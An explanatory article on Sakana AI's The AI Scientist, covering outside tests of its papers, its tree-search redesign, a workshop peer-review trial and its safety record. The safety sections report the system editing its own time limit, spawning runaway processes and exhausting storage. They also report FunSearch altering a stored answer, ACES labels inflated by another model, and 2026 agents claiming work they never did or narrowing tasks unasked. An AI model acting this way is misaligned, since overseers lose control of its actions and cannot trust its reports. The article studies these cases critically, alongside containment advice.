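The system labelled all 12 ideas as novel, including the two seed ideas that the researchers had supplied and knew weren't new. One of its own ideas was micro-batching, a well-known training technique. Five of the 12 experiments failed because of coding errors. Another was meant to compare four settings but used the same one throughout, which invalidated the result.

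The seven finished papers had a median of five references, and only five of their 34 references dated from 2020 or later. Four papers contained wrong or invented numbers, and one still had the placeholder "Conclusions Here". Another presented a cut in training time from 116 to 115 seconds as a gain in energy efficiency, although memory use had gone up.

Even so, Beel and colleagues found it remarkable that the system could produce a complete paper for $6 to $15. The papers they generated cost about $6 each in model fees and took about 3.5 hours of human work each, including a share of the 15 hours spent writing the template. They compared the papers' quality to the work of an unmotivated undergraduate rushing to meet a deadline.

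This small test used one dataset and a model the developers had already found to be worse than Sonnet 3.5. The failure rate wasn't unusually high, though. In the developers' own diffusion run, GPT-4o finished only 16 papers from 51 ideas, partly because it struggled with the LaTeX typesetting language.

Beel and colleagues also found the automated reviewer too strict. It rejected nine of ten human-written papers, including four of the five that people had accepted. This is probably because GPT-4o is too strict when it makes the accept-or-reject decision itself. In the 2024 preprint's tests, it wrongly accepted 4% of rejected papers and wrongly rejected 76% of accepted ones. The more lenient figures in the table come from ignoring that decision and accepting any paper that scored at least 6.

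Lu and colleagues had already listed most of these faults in their own account of the system's limitations. They wrote that it often produces similar ideas, fails to implement many of them and sometimes implements one incorrectly in a way that is hard to notice. It runs too few experiments for a fair comparison and struggles to tell which of two numbers is larger. An early version invented a table of results because its instructions always required one. The team advised readers to treat the papers as hints of promising ideas and not to take their findings at face value. The outside test was more damning about novelty, since the check meant to filter out known ideas didn't reject any.

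### The template-free version

Two weaknesses of the first version were that people had to write a template for every new topic and that each experiment built only on the one before. In the template-free version, the language model begins with something like a grant proposal, searching the literature as it writes. It then works through four stages:

1. **Preliminary investigation** ends when a basic version of the experiment runs.
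2. **Tuning** adjusts settings such as the learning rate, until training is stable and the code works on at least two datasets.
3. **The main experiments** test the idea itself until the computing budget runs out.
4. **Ablation studies** remove or change parts of the method to find out which ones matter.

Each stage is a tree search. A node is one attempt at the experiment, with its plan, code, results and plots. The system runs the code for up to an hour and marks the node as buggy if the code crashes. If the code works, a model that can read images checks the plots and marks the node as buggy if a legend is missing or an axis is misleading.

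The system then picks several nodes to extend in parallel. With a fixed probability it chooses a buggy node and tries to repair it. Otherwise it tries to improve a working node, which GPT-4o selects as the most promising based on the scores, the course of training and the plots. At the end of a stage, a language model selects the best node as the starting point for the next stage, and the system repeats the selected experiments with different random seeds to measure how much the results vary. The whole process takes several hours to more than 15 hours.

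A bad result no longer ends the project, because the search can go back to an earlier attempt. But the search favours attempts that a language model rates highly, and these may not be the fairest tests of the idea.

### The workshop trial

To see how people would judge the system's papers, the team submitted three to an ICLR 2025 workshop called "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", which focuses on negative results and the limits of deep learning. The organisers and the conference's leadership agreed in advance. The reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions came from an AI system, but not which ones, and could opt out of reviewing them.

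People chose the papers but didn't edit them. According to the supplement by Yamada and colleagues, two of the papers came from a shared pool of 25 ideas and the third from a pool of 136. (The 2025 preprint says each pool had about twenty ideas.) From the selected ideas, the system made 30 experimental attempts and 37 write-ups, and the team picked one write-up for each idea. They looked for a good fit with the workshop, code that correctly implemented the idea, and clean formatting. For the third paper, they also found suitable datasets and steered the system towards practical applications.

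The researchers argue that this selection only saved money, since the same papers would have existed without it. That is true of the individual papers, but it leaves open how often the system produces one good enough to submit. Yamada and colleagues say they aimed to find out whether at least one paper could pass, not how often that happens.

One of the three papers received scores of 6, 7 and 6, which put it in roughly the top 45% of submissions, and the organisers said they would in all likelihood have accepted it. The other two fell short of the standard for acceptance. The team withdrew the successful paper, as it had planned to do whatever the outcome, to avoid setting a precedent before researchers had agreed on rules for AI-written work.

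The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference. If three papers each had an independent 70% chance of acceptance, at least one would be accepted 97% of the time. The trial is therefore good evidence that the system can write a paper experts take seriously, but weak evidence that it usually does. The team's researchers judged one paper good enough for the workshop and none good enough for the main conference.

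The successful paper describes a penalty on large changes in a network's internal representations from one step to the next, meant to help the network handle new combinations of familiar parts. On simple arithmetic expressions, the penalty didn't help and sometimes made learning worse. Reviewers liked the clear account of a negative result but wanted a better explanation of why the idea was expected to work.

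When the team inspected the code, they found that about 57% of the test examples also appeared in the training data, which is a serious problem for a study of generalisation. The paper was unclear about which part of the network the penalty applied to. The reviewer who gave it a 7 described the penalty as acting on the network's hidden states, but it acted on the representations of the input. The paper also credited a 2016 textbook for a type of network that dates from 1997.

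Neither of the two reviews the team published mentions the overlap in the data, which is hard to spot without the code. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025), a study of AI scientist systems, tested whether a language model could detect such problems. The model was right about data leakage 45.5% of the time when given only the paper, about the same as guessing, and 80% of the time when also given the code and logs.

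### Newer models and more computing

For the *Nature* paper, the team also ran the system with several language models, from GPT-4 to Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5. The automated reviewer gave higher scores to papers from newer models, and release date accounted for about half of the variation in scores (R² = 0.517). Scores also rose when the template-free version could try more experimental nodes, up to 30 per paper. The average score stayed at around 4 or below, which the researchers regard as borderline for a workshop.

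The same reviewer scored all the papers, so its leniency affects the trend less than it affects any single score. The trend could still overstate scientific progress, because newer models may be better at writing papers that look convincing, and the reviewer judges only the paper, not the code behind it. But the newest models in the comparison date from 2025, so the results don't show what the system could do with the much stronger models available now.

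Yamada and colleagues also report one piece of evidence about the quality of the system's ideas. A human team later published an idea very similar to one of them in a peer-reviewed physics journal, and other researchers praised it. The human team carried out the idea better. The developers think their system still lacks the judgement to tell whether an odd result is a bug or a discovery.

*Nature* has made the referees' reports on the paper available, and names Lu Chen, Julian Togelius and Kai Yu among the referees.

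## What have Lu and his co-authors said about safety and the future of research, and how has it held up?

The AI Scientist runs code that a language model has just written, and during development in 2024 some of that code did things the developers hadn't planned for. Lu and his colleagues describe these incidents in a short passage on safe code execution in their paper on the first version. A longer passage on ethics covers misuse, peer review and dangerous research. The paper has six authors, so these positions are the team's and not Lu's alone.

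### The 2024 incidents

In one run, the system added a command to its experiment file that launched the same file again. Each copy started another, and the number of processes grew out of control until someone had to stop it. In another run, the system changed the code to save a checkpoint, a copy of the network in training, after every update, which took up nearly a terabyte of storage. When experiments ran past the team's time limit, the system sometimes tried to extend the limit instead of making the code faster. It also occasionally imported unfamiliar Python libraries, which may contain harmful code.

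The same freedom sometimes helped. The team forgot to create the results folder in the template for the grokking experiments, and The AI Scientist caught and fixed the resulting error in every run that produced a paper.

When Sakana AI announced The AI Scientist, it presented the relaunching script and the time limit as "bloopers" and wrote that the system "occasionally tries to increase its chance of success". That wording suggests that the system acted with a purpose, which the incidents don't establish.

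### Debugging, or working around a limit?

The time limit matters most here because the researchers imposed it deliberately. The system's behavior has an ordinary explanation. When an experiment ran too long, the pipeline reported the timeout to Aider, the coding assistant, much as it reported a crash, and asked for a fix. Programmers often deal with a timeout by raising the limit, and a model trained on their code could easily learn to do the same. The missing folder fits this explanation too, because there the system also removed an obstacle to the run. An error message doesn't necessarily show that the missing folder was the developers' mistake and the time limit was their decision.

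The researchers wanted shorter experiments, but the system treated their limit as another setting it could change. This interpretation is more worrying, and it doesn't require the model to have intended anything. Lu and colleagues call the behavior creative but write that bypassing an experimenter's constraints has "potential implications for AI safety". A system that did the same with access to laboratory equipment or a company's servers could do serious damage, even if it was only debugging.

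*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) includes the episode, under the heading "The AI Scientist Breaks Out of Constraints", in a collection of 26 anecdotes about AI systems that surprised their developers. (This Lu is Cong Lu, and Chris Lu is not an author.) The collection also includes FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model writes programs and an automatic evaluator scores them. Alex Novikov, who worked on FunSearch, told Dharna and colleagues that the search once found where the correct answer was stored in the computer's memory and changed it to make it easier to match.

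FunSearch keeps the programs that score well and builds on them, so a program that cheats successfully gets passed on. The AI Scientist did not select for longer time limits in this way. A language model was responding to a message about a timeout. The episode is therefore weak evidence about what happens when a system optimises hard against its restrictions, but it does show that a model can get around a restriction without selection pressure, because changing the limit is the easiest fix.

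Ordinary debugging is probably the better explanation for the change. Nothing in the published descriptions suggests that the system hid it or had any aim beyond finishing the experiment. But that offers little reassurance to anyone deciding what the next version may access or change.

The published accounts also differ on how well the team had contained the system. In 2024 Lu and colleagues wrote that their implementation had "minimal direct sandboxing". A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits what running code can reach or change. Dharna and colleagues, writing in August 2026, place the incidents in a controlled sandbox and add that the system changed the time limit from two hours to four. Both accounts could be true if the program had few restrictions of its own but ran on an isolated machine. Even then, the isolation can't have included tight limits on storage or the number of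 processes, or the first two incidents would have ended much sooner.

### What the team recommended

Lu and colleagues advise anyone who runs the system to isolate it strictly. They suggest limiting its storage, blocking internet access except to Semantic Scholar, and running it in a container, which separates its programs and files from the rest of the machine. A storage limit would have stopped the checkpoints from piling up, and a container can cap the number of processes. A separate program that the system can't access has to enforce the time limit, because the model can edit a limit set in its own code.

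To catch scientific errors, Lu and his co-authors suggest using a second model to look for mistakes in the code and an automated verifier to try to reproduce each result independently. Until such checks exist, they want people to inspect the implementation before trusting the numbers.

Lu and his co-authors worry more about what the system might explore. If someone asked it to find interesting new biological materials and connected it to a "cloud lab", where robots carry out experiments, it could create a dangerous virus or poison even if its overseer didn't intend it to. A request for interesting new software could similarly produce malware. They conclude that machine learning researchers need to "immediately prioritize" learning how to make such systems explore safely and in line with human values.

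This is harder than forbidding a list of known dangers, because exploratory systems are meant to find things nobody has thought of. Dharna and colleagues give the example of researchers who used reinforcement learning to control the plasma in a tokamak, a type of fusion reactor. The controller kept the plasma stable by using magnetic coils meant for another purpose, but this put so much mechanical strain on the machine that the physicists asked the team not to use the method again. No engineer would have used the coils that way, so nobody had thought to rule it out. The researchers then retrained the controller without those coils, and it still kept the plasma stable.

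That remedy worked because experts noticed signs of trouble before anything failed. With a new virus, the first warning might come too late, so limits on what the equipment can make would have to be in place beforehand.

In the 2024 paper, Lu and colleagues also propose several of the steps that would raise these risks. They suggest letting future versions fetch data and models from the internet, work on their own code, and run biology and chemistry experiments in robotic laboratories. They would allow the internet access and laboratory work only if it "can be done safely", but they don't say what would count as safe enough. They also say they aim to produce "self-improving AI in a closed-loop system using open models". They released the first version's code publicly, so each user can choose whether to follow their advice on isolation.

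Some outside commentators thought the system was weak. The Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2024) said "Is it good? Not really" and reported that experts found the papers trivial and poorly reasoned. According to the same episode, the system's creators defended it by saying that less than ten percent of its output was hallucination. Poor research skills make a deliberately designed virus less likely, but they offer less protection against accidents, since the runaway processes and the terabyte of checkpoints required no scientific ability.

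### Lu's interviews

Lu discussed this work on two podcasts. In June 2024, he and Matthew Jackson talked about learned reinforcement learning algorithms on the AutoML podcast. Audible lists three questions from the episode: how expressive a learned algorithm can be while still performing well, how to get the data it needs to generalise, and how to make the result easy to use. These questions also indicate where people were still needed. Someone had to decide how much freedom to give the search and which tasks to train on, as Lu's team had done for Discovered Policy Optimisation.

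In March 2025, Lu appeared with Robert Lange and Cong Lu on Machine Learning Street Talk. The episode outline on Metacast's *Sakana AI* (2025) page includes time limits as a way to control agents, reward functions that encode alignment and taste, the balance between AI knowledge and human understanding, and conferences run by AI. The guests also discussed whether a language model's creativity can go beyond recombining its training data. None of the headings mentions misuse or dangerous research. The outline doesn't say which guest held which view, so it doesn't show what Lu himself thinks about these subjects.

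The short description of the OpenAI work on Lu's website makes his direction clear, but not what safeguards he thinks the work needs. The calls for isolation, labelling and alignment come from papers he co-wrote.

### Can the system have important new ideas?

The team expected AI to change scientists' work without making scientists less important. In its announcement, Sakana AI predicted that they would "move up the food chain". Lu and colleagues imagined The AI Scientist making a first attempt at the many ideas researchers never have time to pursue. They said they were unsure whether such a system could come up with anything as important as diffusion models or the Transformer, the network design behind modern language models.

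Jeff Clune, one of the senior authors, was much more confident by March 2026. In UBC Computer Science's *Researchers create an “AI Scientist” that conducts its own scientific research* (2026), he calls the *Nature* paper "the dawn of a new chapter in human history", in which autonomous AI scientists radically accelerate progress.

The first version explored less widely than that language suggests. Beel and colleagues tested it on recommendation algorithms, using a template with 6,260 characters of code. Aider added an average of 529 characters in its first round of edits, then 118, 83, 66 and 21 in later rounds. Short changes can still be original, as the loss functions GPT-4 invented for DiscoPOP were. But Beel and colleagues read the code too, and found that the system reworked their template and didn't devise new methods. They also concluded that it "cannot critically assess its own results".

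Other systems have provided much stronger evidence that AI can produce new knowledge. FunSearch had already made the largest improvement in 20 years to the best known lower bound for the cap set problem, which is to find the most points one can choose from a high-dimensional grid without any three lying on a line. Dharna and colleagues report that AI-assisted work has now resolved long-standing conjectures of the mathematician Paul Erdős, and that AI has solved some important open problems on its own.

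In FunSearch, people chose the problem and a program could check each answer, so the researchers could run a very large search and discard whatever failed. Dharna and colleagues attribute AI's main successes in science so far to careful problem formulation and strong checks. The AI Scientist has to choose its own question and then judge whether a messy set of experiments has answered it, usually without a definite test.

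Lange has described the remaining difficulty in similar terms. In Machine Learning Street Talk's *When AI Discovers The Next Transformer* (2026), recorded without Chris Lu, he discussed Shinka Evolve, a system that uses language models to evolve programs. According to the episode's summary, current AI is much better at solving a problem that someone has already set than at formulating one. Lange also thinks results are harder to verify than to generate. If Lange is right, scientists who move into higher-level roles will spend much of their time choosing questions and checking answers.

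### Have the papers become more trustworthy?

In 2024 Lu and colleagues predicted that the system's trustworthiness would "increase dramatically in the coming years" as language models improved. The best recent test of that idea uses other agents. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked ten scientists, most of them from US national laboratories, to suggest follow-ups to their own published or forthcoming papers. This produced 15 open problems in fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science. One was to find how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate before its output fails.

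Each of nine agents received the original paper, its code and data, and a full description of what the follow-up had to achieve. The agents could use the internet and had no time limit. When an agent stopped early, the researchers restarted it up to five times so it could review and improve its work. A grading agent then checked whether the work was honest and complete, and whether it met the scientist's standard for success.

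None of the 135 papers passed all three checks, and 114 failed the honesty check. Most often, an agent had claimed work it never did, reported numbers that contradicted its own records, or described a method that didn't match its code. These errors resemble the invented results table and the wrongly reported GPUs in the 2024 papers.

Progress between models was nevertheless large. GPT-6 Astra passed the honesty check on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on 6 and Claude Opus 5.5 on 4, while the other six agents never passed. The team's prediction therefore looks partly right, since by this measure the best model now usually reports its work honestly, but most of the agents tested never did.

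The way the papers were graded affects how far these figures can be trusted. GPT-6 Astra, which had the best score, graded all the papers, including its own. The grading was also strict, because a paper failed if it failed any one item. Lee and colleagues call the 114 papers "not honest", but a mismatch between a paper and its code can be a careless mistake, as it can when the researcher is human.

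The agents' working records help explain the failures. Lee and colleagues found that agents checked their own work too leniently, didn't go back often enough when an approach failed, and narrowed the task without being asked. Narrowing the task resembles the time-limit incident, because the agent again makes its job easier by changing the terms it was given. It can be harder to notice in a paper than a changed time limit, since a reader may not know what the agent was supposed to do.

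Experts had already chosen a worthwhile question for these agents, an advantage The AI Scientist did not have. The agents had difficulty carrying out the research and reporting it, problems that Lu and colleagues expected better models to fix.

### The strain on peer review

The team's most immediate concern in 2024 was that people would overwhelm reviewers with automated papers. This is easy to believe, since the team's own experiments that year produced hundreds of papers in about a week, largely on a single machine with eight GPUs. That is several times as many as the whole ICLR workshop later received.

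Lu and colleagues proposed that authors and reviewers label any paper or review that AI had substantially written. For the workshop trial, the team also obtained approval from the University of British Columbia's ethics board, according to Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication*. In a talk about the template-free version, Yamada and colleagues called for community norms on AI-written research and warned that checking a system's output takes a lot of time.

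Disclosure has become the usual compromise, but Scientific American reports that journals and conferences generally lack reliable tools for detecting AI-written work. Disclosure therefore depends on authors' honesty, and anyone trying to flood a conference with AI-written papers has an incentive to hide their origin.

Other groups were already submitting AI-written papers for peer review. According to Scientific American, the company Intology said that its system, Zochi, had a paper accepted for the main proceedings of the Association for Computational Linguistics' annual meeting, a leading conference on language research. People checked Zochi's results before submission and corresponded with reviewers. The Autoscience Institute said that ICLR workshops had accepted papers from its system before accepting any from The AI Scientist.

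Automated reviewers are an obvious alternative if people can't read everything, but Lu and colleagues warned that widespread use of theirs could lower the quality of reviews and introduce bias. In the same paper, they imagined entire conferences run by AI. By 2026, Sakana AI was presenting the automated reviewer as a way to evaluate AI-generated science "without exhausting human reviewers".

An anecdote in *AI Finds A Way* shows how this could go wrong. In a system called ACES, one language model wrote programming puzzles and another labelled the skills each puzzle required, so that the collection would cover a wide range. In one experiment, the first model began adding comments that described simple puzzles as needing advanced skills. The second model copied those descriptions into its labels without checking the code, which made the collection appear far more varied than it was. The AI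 Scientist's automated reviewer, which never sees the code, could be misled even more easily.
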